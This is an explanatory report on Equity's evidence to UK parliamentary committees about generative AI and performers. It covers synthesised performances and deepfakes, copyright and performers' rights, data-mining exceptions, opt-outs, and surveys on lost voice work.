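# Paul W. Fleming's and Equity's evidence to the UK Parliament on generative AI, copyright and performers

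## The evidence sessions and the law the witnesses were discussing

Paul W. Fleming is the general secretary of Equity, the British trade union for actors, dancers, directors, stage managers, voice artists and other entertainment workers. The union dates from 1930 and had 50,000 members by December 2024, according to Equity's *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee for the Employment Rights Bill* (2024). Fleming appeared before two parliamentary committees, in October 2022 and May 2023, to describe how artificial intelligence (AI) was affecting members' work and what Parliament should change. Liam Budd, the union's industrial official for recorded media, appeared before a third in December 2024. They mainly discussed generative AI, which is software that developers train on large collections of existing text, pictures, sound or video to produce new material of the same kind.

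Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who investigate a subject. They invite witnesses, question them in public and publish the transcript. Other people and organisations can send written evidence, which Parliament normally publishes under a reference number. The committee then writes a report with recommendations, and the government replies. Ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations or do what witnesses request.

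### Who spoke, and when

The first session, on 11 October 2022, was part of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022), an inquiry into the prospects of the creative industries as a whole. Fleming gave evidence alongside Dan Conway of the Publishers Association and Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex. Fleming named three gaps in the law, from least to most important: the lack of a clear right over one's own image, the mining of performances as data, and the weak protection of filmed performances. Peers debated the committee's report, *At risk: our creative future*, on 7 July 2023 (Hansard, *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2023).

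Fleming gave evidence again on 10 May 2023 for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), alongside Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music, the music industry's umbrella body. Kevin Brennan, a member of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, joined as a guest and declared that he belonged to the Musicians' Union, had received hospitality from UK Music and had a brother in Equity. When Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, asked for a single recommendation, Fleming recommended ratifying the Beijing Treaty, a 2012 agreement on performers' rights in film and television, and making the changes to copyright law that would follow from it.

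Budd gave evidence to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 11 December 2024 (*British film and high-end television 2*, 2024). He appeared alongside Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant, and Ed Newton-Rex, head of Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. Budd wanted ministers to abandon any scheme that would make rights holders opt out of AI training. He also asked for image rights, moral rights that performers could not sign away, enforcement of data protection law, and certainty that nobody could use an old contract as permission to train AI.

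Neither of Fleming's panels included an AI developer. The MPs who questioned Budd had just heard from three companies that use AI in film-making, but all three stressed consent or licensed data. One of the witnesses, Benjamin Field of Deep Fusion Films, had been writing AI policy alongside Equity and other industry bodies.

Equity was an interested party. It bargains over performers' pay, and its *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022) reports that the union's distribution service paid out more than £59.1 million in royalties and other secondary payments between late 2017 and March 2022. Stronger legal rights would improve Equity's position in negotiations, and Fleming said openly that this was their purpose. His testimony is strongest on contracts, casting and bargaining, which the union deals with every day. He claimed little authority on technology and legal drafting. He described himself to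 both committees as a trade union bureaucrat, and answered "I do not have a clue" when Tracey Crouch asked whether the changes he wanted would need primary legislation.

### The written evidence

Fleming's spoken answers are his own, while Equity's written submissions set out the union's position and are harder to trace. Two other inquiries covered related subjects. The actor John Hollingworth gave oral evidence for the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Creator remuneration* (2023) on 19 September 2023. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright*, an inquiry into transparency, licensing and ways for creators to enforce their rights, held its last session in January 2026 without hearing from the union.

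| Inquiry | Written evidence from Equity | Date and reference number |
|---|---|---|
| A creative future (Lords, 2022) | None found; a peer asked Fleming for a list of questions | None found |
| Governance of AI (Commons, 2023) | The chair referred to reading some; text not found | None found |
| Creator remuneration (Commons, 2023) | None found | None found |
| British film and high-end television 2 (Commons, 2024) | A submission on AI training and copyright; full text not found | None found |
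| Employment Rights Bill (Commons, 2024) | A submission on union law, sick pay and casting fees, with nothing on AI | December 2024; number not found |
| AI and copyright (Lords, 2025–26) | None on the committee's witness list | Not applicable |

The list of questions in the first row stems from Fleming's remark to the peers that the whole subject came down to some straightforward questions for legislators. Lord Foster of Bath asked him to write them down and send them in, and Baroness Stowell, the chair, repeated the request as she closed the session. No published list has been found, so it is unknown whether Fleming sent one. There is also little evidence of a 2023 submission. Greg Clark, chairing, began a question to Fleming with the words "From reading your evidence", but the transcript lists no document under its heading for witnesses' written evidence.

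The trade magazine Broadcast reported the contents of Equity's submission to the film and television inquiry. The union wrote that "unethical models built on dirty data cannot become the norm" and opposed a new copyright exception for AI training, even one with an opt-out. It wanted the operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models to comply with UK copyright law even if they train their models abroad, and to disclose which protected works they had scraped.

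The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) is separate from Equity, despite its name, and collects payments due to performers and passes them on. The witness list in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) has two BECS entries, AIC0018 (a joint submission with Directors UK) and AIC0019, and none for Equity. In the joint submission, BECS asked for a legal right to payment from AI developers that creators could not waive, administered by collecting societies. Fleming, Equity's general secretary, had told the same committee in 2022 that the union did not favour statutory remuneration of this general kind because its negotiated agreements paid better. He did want a legal duty to pay, but as a way to get games companies to negotiate.

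### One actor in one television drama

Most of the legal argument concerns the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Suppose an actor plays a detective in a six-part television drama that an independent production company makes for a broadcaster.

Copyright protects the script, the music and the filmed recording as separate works, and the actor is not an author of any of them. The writer starts out owning the copyright in the script. The producer and the principal director count as joint authors of the film, a term that in the Act includes television. Contracts then usually transfer these rights to the production company or a distributor.

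She instead has performers' rights, which are in a separate part of the Act. Nobody may record her live performance without her consent, and she has rights over how the recording is used, including copying it, selling copies and putting it online. She can transfer or license her rights over the recording, and normally does so before filming starts. Budd told the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee that performers typically assign or license their rights to the producer. BECS says screen performers typically do not control how others exploit the films and programmes they appear in.

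If an AI company copies all six episodes of a drama to train a model, the production company is the obvious party to object. Whether the actor can object too depends on her contract. Pavis distinguished for the MPs between clauses that transfer rights only for that drama, which leave the actor fairly well protected, and clauses that transfer all rights for ever, for existing and future technologies. Pavis said that these broad buy-outs were becoming standard.

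Fleming put the actor's position more starkly in 2022, when he told the peers that there was "no copyright protection for a performer's performance" and that Laurence Olivier's Hamlet was "not protected, not really". The first statement is right if copyright is taken strictly, as separate from performers' rights. The second goes too far, because performers' rights cover recordings of actors as well as singers. The law treats sound and screen performances differently mainly in moral rights.

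Moral rights protect a person's connection with the work rather than the income from it. They let a performer insist on being named and object to a distortion that harms her reputation. She cannot sell them, though UK law lets her waive them. If the actor reads the audiobook of the detective story, she has moral rights in that recording. In the television version, they cover only the sound of her performance, a limit Equity complained about in 2022. The right to a credit applies only if she asserts it. Equity cannot do this for her, so it has encouraged agents to put a clause asserting the right in contracts.

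An exception to copyright lets people use a work without permission. The text and data mining (TDM) exception, which Parliament passed in 2014, is the one that matters for AI. It allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis for non-commercial research, and a parallel rule covers recordings of performances. A university linguist could copy a drama to study regional accents, but a company building a voice generator for sale could not rely on the exception. Guadamuz told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers had proposed removing the non-commercial restriction in June 2022.

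The Beijing Treaty would give performers economic and moral rights in audiovisual recordings. The UK has signed it but, as of April 2026, had not ratified it. A government that signs a treaty signals support and takes on a duty not to undermine it, but the treaty's terms bind the state only once it ratifies. Even a ratified treaty does not by itself change the law in British courts, so the actor could not sue over a distorted scene until Parliament amended the 1988 Act. Fleming told MPs that ratification would require an update to the Act, which is normal practice. He also said that the UK had "committed to ratifying" the treaty, and Budd spoke of the government's "obligation to implement" it. Ministers may have made promises, but a signature alone creates no legal duty to ratify.

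Much of the actor's protection comes from outside the Act. A collective agreement is a deal between a union and employers or producers that sets minimum pay and terms for everyone who works under it. Individual contracts incorporate those terms, and a performer with a good agent can negotiate better ones. Equity's agreement with Pact, the trade body for independent producers, sets the minimum for actors, dancers and stunt performers in film and television, according to The Canary. Fleming said 95% of British film and television is made on union agreements, so the detective drama would almost certainly be covered, but a video game based on it probably would not be. Equity signed its first agreement for voice work in games, with the studio OMUK, only in December 2021.

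### Equity's demands of April 2022

The union had put its case in writing six months before Fleming first spoke to the Lords. *Stop AI Stealing the Show* combined a survey of performers with a legal argument, four commitments to members and six demands on the government:

- amend the 1988 Act to protect performers against performance synthesisation, Equity's term for using AI to make a performance that nobody gave
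- add image rights to the Act, with a public register like the one in Guernsey
- implement the Beijing Treaty urgently
- adopt the parts of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive that help creators to see what their work earns, to claim more if their share is disproportionately low, and to take back rights that nobody is using
- make creators' rights a key part of the National AI Strategy
- research the effect of AI on entertainment and on performers' rights

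Equity promised to seek agreements with AI companies, add AI terms to its film, television and radio agreements, secure consent and payment for the reuse of old performances (including those of members who had died), and teach members how to protect themselves.

The first demand rests on the wording of the Act, which controls recordings and copies. Software could generate a new scene in which the detective, with the actor's face and voice, confesses to a murder. Equity argued that this would imitate her without recording her or copying a recording, and so would fall outside her rights. It proposed that the law count the synthesis of a live performance as a recording, and synthesis from an existing recording as a copy. Failing that, Parliament could create a separate right over reproductions of a performance.

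The argument is plausible, but the report calls the law "uncertain" and then, within two paragraphs, treats the point as settled. Whoever built the software may well have copied the actor's recordings to train it, and that copying could infringe her rights whatever the finished scene is called. Pavis told MPs in 2024 that a tool trained on unlicensed material had likely carried the infringement through to its output. Fleming called synthesis "an untested area of law" in 2023. Pavis's agreement with Budd in 2024 is expert support for the union's reading of the Act, but it is hardly independent, because she devised the amendments that Equity adopted in 2022.

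Data mining was not among the six demands. Fleming added it to his list in October 2022, after the government had proposed its wider exception. When a peer asked ministers what assessment they had made of AI's effect on performers in light of the report, they replied, in an answer published by the UK Parliament, that the UK's framework already included strong protections for performers' rights. They added that Equity was one of 88 respondents to their recent consultation on AI and intellectual property. Equity had complained in the report that neither that consultation nor the one before it included a specific question about strengthening those rights.

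## What AI does to performers' work: synthesised performances, deepfakes and lost income

Equity focused its legal argument on synthesised performances, which no performer actually gave. Performers are also affected by software that alters or multiplies their real performances, and Fleming distinguished between the two when he described AI's effects to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023.

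Fleming distinguished AI that enhances a performance from performance synthesisation, which produces something "completely new that never happened". Examples of enhancement include a director using software to turn some filmed extras into a horde, or a games studio recording an actor's voice and movements for a character. He used "deepfake" to mean a malicious synthesised performance. He wanted deepfakes banned, but he called other synthesised performances "a new form of work and new art form", which the industry could regulate.

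### Fleming's examples

The multiplied crowd can be hard to classify, even though real people ran over the hill, because a studio may reuse their scans later. John Hollingworth, the actor who gave evidence for BECS, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in September 2023 about a large film he had worked on. Cameras scanned all the actors and extras so that the effects team could build an army of thousands from their bodies, and he did not know what the studio could do with the scans later. One respondent to Equity's 2022 survey learned only afterwards that a production could reuse a body scan in related media as well as in the film. A studio can use a stored scan to make an extra do things she never did on set, which is synthesisation by Fleming's definition. The category therefore depends on what the producer later does with a recording, which the performer often cannot know when she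 signs.

Fleming's standard example of synthesisation was a radio advert for windscreens. He said computers increasingly assemble such adverts from a mash-up of different people's voices. No performer reads the script, listeners don't recognise any of the voices, and the people whose voices were used may never find out. Fleming objected to the lost work and the scraping of recordings, but did not suggest that such adverts deceived anyone.

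Lucasfilm recreated Peter Cushing for *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016), more than twenty years after his death. Fleming said there was "nothing fake about it", because Equity had negotiated payment and protections for the estate. However, the consent came from the estate rather than Cushing himself. The film is also an odd example of a performance that nobody gave, because another actor, Guy Henry, played the scenes on set and effects artists gave him Cushing's face. *Virtually Parkinson* is a better example. Its producer, Benjamin Field, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in December 2024 that his company had licensed the voice of the late interviewer Michael Parkinson.

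Fleming's last example was a computer-generated reading of *The Hobbit* in Stephen Fry's voice, which somebody had put online without Fry's consent. He used it to show that AI threatened famous performers as well as jobbing ones. He did not call it a deepfake or suggest that it was malicious.

### Consent or malice

Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, asked Fleming whether deepfakes were inherently malicious. Fleming's answer used two tests, permission and malice. He considered the Cushing performance acceptable because the rights holders had agreed to it, but then defined deepfakes as "malicious performance synthesisation". Metcalfe took him to mean that synthesised performances have permission and deepfakes do not, and Fleming did not correct him.

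The two tests give different results for the Fry reading, which had no consent and no obvious malice, and for the case of Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor whose lawsuit Equity described in 2022. Standing alleged that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had taken recordings she made for a translation job and used her voice as a feature of the app. A company that does this wants a convenient voice and probably bears the actor no ill will. Fleming's ban would cover both cases if lack of consent is enough to make something a deepfake, but neither if malice is required.

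Fleming cannot have separated deepfakes from other synthesised performances by consent alone, though, because every windscreen advert built from scraped voices would then be a deepfake, and he plainly treated those adverts as a problem of work and pay. His position makes most sense if three situations are treated separately: bargaining where the performer or estate has agreed, a ban where the maker is malicious, and a right to refuse or charge where someone copies a performer for profit or amusement without asking. Fleming had no name for unauthorised copies made without malice, but many of the complaints that Equity collected concern them. One performer's voice was used in national advertising campaigns that the performer believed the contract did not allow. The union's members seem to have cared more about consent than motive. In the 2022 survey, 94% of respondents wanted a law against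 manipulating people's images with AI without their consent, and 93% wanted similar protection for performances.

The best estimate of how often this happens comes from *UK Audiovisual Performers (2024)*, a survey by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that 8% of the performers surveyed had had a digital lookalike or soundalike made without their consent. Companies had asked 19% to supply images or audio to make one. BECS commissioned the survey but did not control the analysis. About 12% of the members invited took part, giving 2,469 responses, so people with a grievance may be over-represented.

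Fleming cited SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, as finding that over 90% of deepfakes affecting its members were pornographic and that most showed women. Equity's report gave SAG-AFTRA's estimate as 96% of all deepfakes, not just those affecting members. Both figures support his case for a ban, but they don't measure how common cloned voices are in adverts or audiobooks.

A case that the Scottish actor Briony Monroe was pursuing in early 2026 may test the unnamed category. She believes that the makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated virtual performer, used her likeness to develop the character, according to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*. If she is right, they copied her likeness for commercial purposes, but the character has a different name and does not obviously insult her. Public usage of "deepfake" has meanwhile moved towards the consent test.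 The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) described an open letter from Ian McKellen, Olivia Colman and others as a demand for action against deepfakes.

### The income argument

Fleming worried that AI would make it harder for actors to make a living. He argued that routine jobs pay well enough to let actors take badly paid theatre work, but AI removes those jobs first, and the new work it creates is often in places without union agreements. He did not think AI would destroy acting. He told both committees that his predecessors had faced similar alarms over cinema, and told MPs that film, television and streaming had each added work.

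He told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2022 that radio jingles were repetitive, so producers had to offer decent money to get anyone to do them. The CREATe survey allows a rough check of this, as it grouped performers by their main category of work and reported each group's typical annual earnings from performing, counting only people who spent at least half their working time on it.

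| Main category of work | Respondents | Median yearly income from performing |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 124 | £22,500 |
| Scripted productions | 496 | £22,500 |
| Film for cinemas | 102 | £22,500 |
| Theatre | 223 | £17,500 |
| Video games | 10 | £12,500 |
| TV commercials | 113 | £12,500 |

These figures are annual incomes, not rates for a job, and the researchers calculated them from the midpoints of income bands. They still fit Fleming's claim about voice work, because voice actors typically earn £5,000 more than theatre actors. TV commercials do not fit the pattern. Fleming gave no pay figures for extras.

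The claim that this money subsidises theatre is plausible but harder to check. Audio work was the third most cited important source of income, after scripted productions and theatre, so many actors evidently do more than one of these. The legal consultant Mathilde Pavis similarly told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that actors take jobs in commercials and games which in effect fund independent film. But Ehlinger and colleagues found larger subsidies from outside performing. Other jobs raised the median performer's own income from £17,500 to £22,500, and the median household took in £45,000. In Equity's (2026) survey of over 2,100 members, 62% had to work outside the industry to pay their bills. An actor who loses advert work might therefore do more shifts elsewhere and stay in theatre, but none of the surveys cited here followed individual actors to check.

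Fleming gave examples but no figures for the third step, that AI takes routine work first. He told peers that big-budget films had largely erased extras, though he admitted to MPs that this had been going on for some time. Hollingworth said in 2023 that AI was already taking voiceover jobs. He also said that only four of the 33 people in his drama-school year had told him they had work booked for the next three months, and he blamed the Hollywood strikes for much of the uncertainty. He called residuals, the repeat payments for reuse of a programme, a bigger problem than AI. A fall in actors' work during that period is poor evidence of AI's effects unless they are separated from those of other causes.

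The last step is the weakest economically. Fleming was right that games had little union coverage, but he also presented them as a whole new frontier of income. In the CREATe survey, 321 of the performers working mainly in the profession named games as an important source of income, compared with 733 who named audio work. Work in games is also exposed to AI. Whiting (2025), in *‘I can’t be friends with the machine’*, wrote that generative AI had hit voice actors hard, particularly in video games.

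### The numbers behind the claims

Fleming told peers that Equity had 47,000 members and that "we reckon" 80% to 90% of them earned less than £20,000 a year from the industry, but he gave no source. The CREATe medians confirm that low pay is normal, since more than half of even the committed performers earned around £20,000 or less, but they do not confirm a figure as high as 90%. Equity's 2026 survey, in which 48% of respondents earned under £10,000 from performance-related work, also suggests that low pay is common. Low earnings make performers vulnerable to losing a source of income, but earnings were low before generative AI arrived, so they are not evidence of its effects.

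Fleming's main figures on AI came from a survey that ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses, equal to less than 1% of Equity's membership. He told MPs that over 60% of "our members", and over 90% of audio artists, expected AI to affect their work. The published figures were 65% and 93%, but they were shares of respondents, who were asked whether AI threatened job opportunities in the sector. People worried about AI were probably more likely to respond.

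The same survey found that 18% of respondents, or about 77 people, had done work involving AI. Of that group, 40% had done performance capture, the most common kind, and 29% had done text-to-speech work. This modestly supports Fleming's view that the technology creates jobs as well as removing them. Of those who had done AI work, 79% felt they had not fully understood their rights before signing. Fleming told MPs that well over two thirds of members did not understand their contracts. If this was his source, he generalised from a few dozen people to the whole union. CREATe's much larger survey supports him better, as 60% of its main group lacked confidence that they understood the fees and rights in their contracts.

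### Who would lose the work

Voice artists can often record at home, and Fleming said this made the work especially valuable to women, carers and disabled performers. It was also a way into the profession for Black actors and other under-represented performers, so losing it would narrow the range of people who work in the industry. He told peers that AI would have failed if it left the creative workforce less diverse or more precarious.

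The figures Fleming used to support this point describe the strain on performers from Covid closures and gaps in state help, and do not measure AI's effect. He said that after the pandemic 90% of Black women members of Equity were talking about leaving the industry and 56% of deaf and disabled members had considered it. In 2023 he added that 46% of members had been excluded from the government's pandemic income support.

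CREATe's income data partly support the worry. Disabled performers typically earned £7,500 from performing, against £17,500 for others, so they have less to fall back on. Men and women had the same median earnings, as did Black and white performers, although only 34 Black performers answered that question. The survey did not report which groups depended most on voice work, which Fleming's argument needs to show.

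He also argued that AI was regressive because it learned from the work of a disproportionately white and male group of creators. Andres Guadamuz, the law lecturer on the same panel in 2022, gave peers the example of an image generator that had drawn poor Mexicans with darker skin than rich ones. This is a bias in the generator's output, but it may or may not affect who gets cast.

### Objections

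Kevin Brennan found Fleming "surprisingly" optimistic and asked whether AI was an existential threat to audio artists, apart from a few celebrities who could license their voices. Fleming more or less conceded the point, replying "Quite" and adding that celebrities were at risk too, before he turned to games. His optimism was about performers as a whole, but an audiobook narrator cannot necessarily become a motion-capture artist.

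Aaron Bell argued that the public valued theatre but did not much value windscreen adverts, so the answer was to pay more for theatre and stop supporting the adverts. Fleming agreed about theatre pay and pointed to the loss of nearly £1 billion in public arts funding over ten years. But he said Equity's members had always worked across several fields and had a moral right to earn from the use of their work.

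That reply changes the subject from jobs to recordings. Another MP, Graham Stringer, had already shown that the two issues differ in an exchange with Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music. If a company paid musicians to record all the notes it needed and then had AI write new songs in the style of the Beatles, it might put other musicians out of work without stealing from anyone. Likewise, an advertising firm could pay ten actors properly for their voices and then hire no others. Consent and fair payment would protect those ten, but not the actors who would otherwise have been hired for later adverts. Fleming offered those actors only the hope of other work.

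Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told peers in 2022 that his industry was not seeing AI replace people in consumer books. It used AI for research, stock control and detecting plagiarism, and he expected any effects on jobs to be mainly in specialist titles. Conway spoke for publishers, but 39% of novelists have since said that generative AI has reduced their income, according to the Institute for the Future of Work. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that a third of novelists use AI themselves, mostly for tasks such as looking things up.

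When Baroness Harding compared AI to the printing press, which had enriched the countries that embraced it, Fleming defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He said they had opposed the "deceitful use" of machinery to undercut standard pay, not machinery itself. In 2023 he called himself a Luddite "in the true sense of the word". This is fair history and describes his own position well, but the Luddites lost, which makes them a less comforting precedent.

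### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Fleming's claim about voice work has held up best. In April 2022 Equity quoted a forecast that the best synthetic voices would reach human level within 12 to 24 months. That was too early for acting. In December 2024 Nick Lynes, whose company Flawless makes film-dubbing software, told MPs that synthetic audio still could not manage the full range of a performance and that his firm used voice actors. Voicing an advert is much less demanding. Queen Mary University of London's *Equity map*, a chart of AI's effects on the union's occupations, lists synthetic voices that listeners increasingly cannot tell from human ones, and AI simulations that replace role players in corporate training, another routine job that actors rely on for income. The possible gains include a cloned voice that lets its owner work on several projects at once.

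The clearest count of lost work comes from the US, where 21% of voice actors surveyed by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) reported losing work to AI, according to BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026). A year earlier it was 14%, according to the Chinese games site 3DM's *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026), whose headline wrongly describes the 21% as unemployed. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* lists how respondents found out. Some clients told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, which is good evidence of replacement. In other cases the work stopped with little or no notice, and a client can have many reasons for that. The survey supports Fleming on the direction of change, but the percentage does not measure how much income anyone lost.

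British evidence is broader and less exact. Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future* reported "profound impacts" after researchers spoke to 335 freelance creative workers in a project partnered with Equity and three other unions. The *Brave New World?* report of January 2026, covered by The Stage, pooled surveys that Equity and other creators' organisations had run between 2023 and 2025. It warned that the UK was on the brink of losing "an entire sector", which surveys of members cannot establish. UN News (2026) reported that audiovisual workers may lose 21% of their income as AI-generated content spreads. This figure matches NAVA's only by coincidence, since it is a projection for a whole sector, while NAVA counted people who said they had already lost work.

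In Equity's 2026 survey, only 13% of members who had had their voice or likeness digitally captured felt confident that the results would be used in ways they would know about and be happy with. The survey shows less about jobs. The union secured collective AI protections in film and television that November (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*), but Fleming had seen the greatest danger in radio adverts and games.

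His claim that lost voice work drives actors out of theatre remains untested. In August 2026, researchers in the United States were still recruiting theatre, dance and music workers for what they called the first survey of generative AI's effects on performing artists' income and careers. In their appeal, published in ArtsJournal's *Performing artists*, they described the subject as having "lots of discussion but little hard data".

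## Training data: consent, data mining and opting out

Developers build synthetic voices from recordings of real ones. Equity's second complaint about AI is that developers often take these recordings without asking. The union does not oppose training itself. Fleming told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that people may well agree to sell their data, but without knowing what will follow or whether the price is fair.

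### Auditions and contracts

Fleming told the MPs that somebody had recently scraped a series of auditions from YouTube, using software to copy them automatically. He did not say who had done it, how many performers it affected or what the recordings were for, so the story is hard to check. An actor who films her own audition is exposed because she has no producer to object for her and no union agreement covers the recording. But she has probably not assigned her rights to anyone, which gives her a better legal claim than she has over most of her paid work. She can use that claim only if she learns of the copying.

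Other performers had given permission without knowing it. Fleming said that in the previous month or so Equity had dealt with dozens of people, mostly after audio sessions, who discovered that they had signed away rights to AI companies. Their agents had not always understood the contracts either. Dozens of complaints do not show how common the problem is, but Fleming was well placed to describe them because they were the union's own casework. The problem needs a different remedy from scraping, because a stronger right to refuse helps performers who were never asked but does little for those who have already signed.

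The same difficulty arises with older work, so in 2024 Budd asked the Culture, Media and Sport Committee for certainty about old contracts. Mathilde Pavis, who appeared beside him, compared a performer's rights to a door and the performer's contract to its hinges, which can swing the door wide open. Pavis wanted broad buy-out clauses closed off or made unenforceable. She pointed out that UK law already protects consumers, employees and some businesses from unfair terms, and that French law sets out what a licence must contain to be enforceable.

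A producer could reasonably object to cancelling old deals wholesale, because a performer who sold every future use of her work in 2005 agreed to that sale. The objection is much weaker where the contract has no clause on new technologies. Even where it has one, neither side could have priced the use of her work in a voice generator in 2005.

Fleming also argued that a performance is more than data. He said the exception that ministers proposed in 2022 had confused the two, with the risk that "all performance becomes data". This is doubtful as a legal point, because the existing research exception already covers recordings of performances without abolishing actors' rights. It works better as an argument about policy. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music told the same MPs that mining health records could do amazing things, and that the creative industries had been caught up in a rule designed for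 that sort of data. Unlike patients with their health records, actors make a living by licensing their performances.

### Who is asked and who is paid

Budd told the MPs that performers' rights often get lost in discussions of unlicensed training because people concentrate on copyright owners. He thought the two groups wanted the same thing, but that performers were more vulnerable because their own images and voices were at stake.

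Suppose a production company owns the copyright in a feature film and an AI developer offers it £100,000 to train a video model on the film. How the deal affects the lead actor depends on her contract.

| Situation | Whom the developer must ask | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| She assigned all rights, for all present and future technologies | The production company | The company; she gets a share only if her contract or a union agreement provides one |
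| She transferred rights for making and distributing this film only | The company and the actor | The company, plus whatever she negotiates for herself |
| Her contract is old and does not mention AI | The company; whether the actor too depends on the wording | Probably the company, unless she challenges it |
| Parliament has passed an exception with an opt-out, and nobody has objected | Nobody | Nobody |

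In the first row, the developer has found the copyright owner, got permission and paid, which is everything that campaigners for licensing ask. The actor may still learn about the deal from the trade press. Protecting copyright therefore protects her only if she has kept something to bargain with or her union has bargained for her. Equity was negotiating AI terms with film and television producers when Budd gave evidence. The unwaivable right to payment that BECS later proposed would also give her some money, but would not let her veto the deal.

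She still has good reason to side with the producer against an exception, because a company that can charge for training has income to share. In the case described in the last row, there is no training income to share.

### The case for an exception

The law lecturer Andres Guadamuz told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2022 that the European Union's 2019 copyright directive has one exception for scientific research and another that lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the owner has reserved the right. He called this opt-out "a good compromise", but said countries were only starting to implement it and nobody knew what would happen. He thought the UK should at least match it, because some companies might otherwise go to France or Amsterdam.

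Guadamuz also told the peers that the UK was already a leader in AI without any change in the law, and gave the example of Stability AI, a British start-up valued at $1 billion. A later court case against the company supported his warning. The picture library Getty Images sued Stability in London, but dropped its main copyright claim after accepting that there was no evidence that the company had trained its image model in the UK. Stability had stayed in Britain but done its training elsewhere. UK courts have therefore still not decided whether training on protected work without a licence infringes copyright. Guadamuz has since told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that such training can infringe copyright.

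Aaron Bell raised a more practical objection with Fleming's panel in 2023. He asked whether every artist would be entitled to a share if a developer trained a model on 10,000 or 100,000 works and the result did not sound like any of them in particular. Njoku-Goodwin replied that each artist could make a commercial agreement. Bell then suggested that there might be enough old or signed-away material for developers to manage without any one minor artist. Nobody pressed Fleming for an answer, but his demand for "proportionate" payment faces the same problem. A payment of £1 million divided equally among 10,000 performers would give each of them £100, before deducting the cost of finding them.

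Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained gave a partial answer in December 2025 by describing existing deals to the Communications and Digital Committee. The publisher HarperCollins had licensed books at $5,000 each, and Stability AI had licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company for a share of revenue while he worked there. Evidently, works can be licensed in large numbers. Neither deal shows that a performer separated from the licence by several contracts would receive much money, but consent can matter even when payment is trivial, because an actor may not want her voice used in a voice generator at any price.

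A week later, three technology trade bodies gave the Communications and Digital Committee the fullest opposing case that any of these inquiries heard. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that AI models learn from public information as people do, and that copyright should apply to what they produce. He said that some models draw on billions of web pages, so licensing each page would be impossible and the value of any one item was "in effect, zero". Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition added that licensing favoured rich companies, because small British firms could not afford the deals that big developers were signing with big publishers.

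Questioning weakened the comparison with human learning. Lord Knight pointed out that somebody has usually paid for the books people read and the television they watch. Viscount Colville asked whether developers make copies, and Sinclair agreed that they do. He called the copying "non-expressive", meaning that it does not pass the work on to an audience, and came close to conceding Equity's legal point by saying that this was why countries needed an exception.

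His argument about value is better, but it applies mainly to the largest models. Antony Walker of techUK told the peers that a small amount of content can be incredibly valuable for refining a model. A voice company that builds a product from a few hours of one narrator's recordings cannot say her contribution is worth nothing, and Equity's audio members complain about this sort of use.

Sinclair also cited a study his association had commissioned, which estimated that 20% to 40% of UK investment in AI, or about £1 billion to £2 billion a year, depended on an exception. The Lords committee noted in its 2026 report that the study measured only investment and left out any loss to the creative industries. The committee also cited the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, which found little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI firms based themselves elsewhere.

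Equity has not really answered Sinclair's argument that it makes no difference to creators whether a company trains a model in Britain or America. If he is right, a strict UK law would drive investment away without protecting anybody. Equity demands that UK copyright law also cover models trained abroad, which would extend national law considerably.

### Why performers cannot easily opt out

Fleming told peers in 2022 that opting out was "highly complex", particularly for an individual. He thought a corporation or a big photojournalism firm might manage it, but a performer would struggle to identify her own work. He did not explain the mechanics of opting out, but other witnesses have since done so.

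The most common way to opt out is a small file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner lists the crawlers (automated visitors) it wants to keep out. Compliance is voluntary. The bigger difficulty for actors is that the website's owner controls the file. YouTube decides which crawlers to list in its file, whoever appears in the videos. If a fan posts a clip from an actor's film on another site, any objection attached to the original page does not cover the copy. Developers and broadcasters can put a marker in the recording itself, but OpenAI told the Lords that such markers can disappear when someone reposts or reformats a file.

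Newton-Rex, who also composes choral music, told peers that choirs buy his scores, perform them and sometimes broadcast the performances without contacting him, so he has no chance to opt those recordings out. An actor who has assigned her rights is in a similar position, and may also have no legal standing to object.

Newton-Rex had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out. He believed that most of the others had missed the email or not understood it. The figure does not prove his explanation, because some may not have minded and he campaigns against opt-outs. It does show that most work would enter the training set because people did not respond. Sinclair cited a different figure: by 2023, 48% of news publishers were blocking OpenAI's crawler. But news publishers run their own websites and have staff to maintain them, which is Fleming's point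 about corporations.

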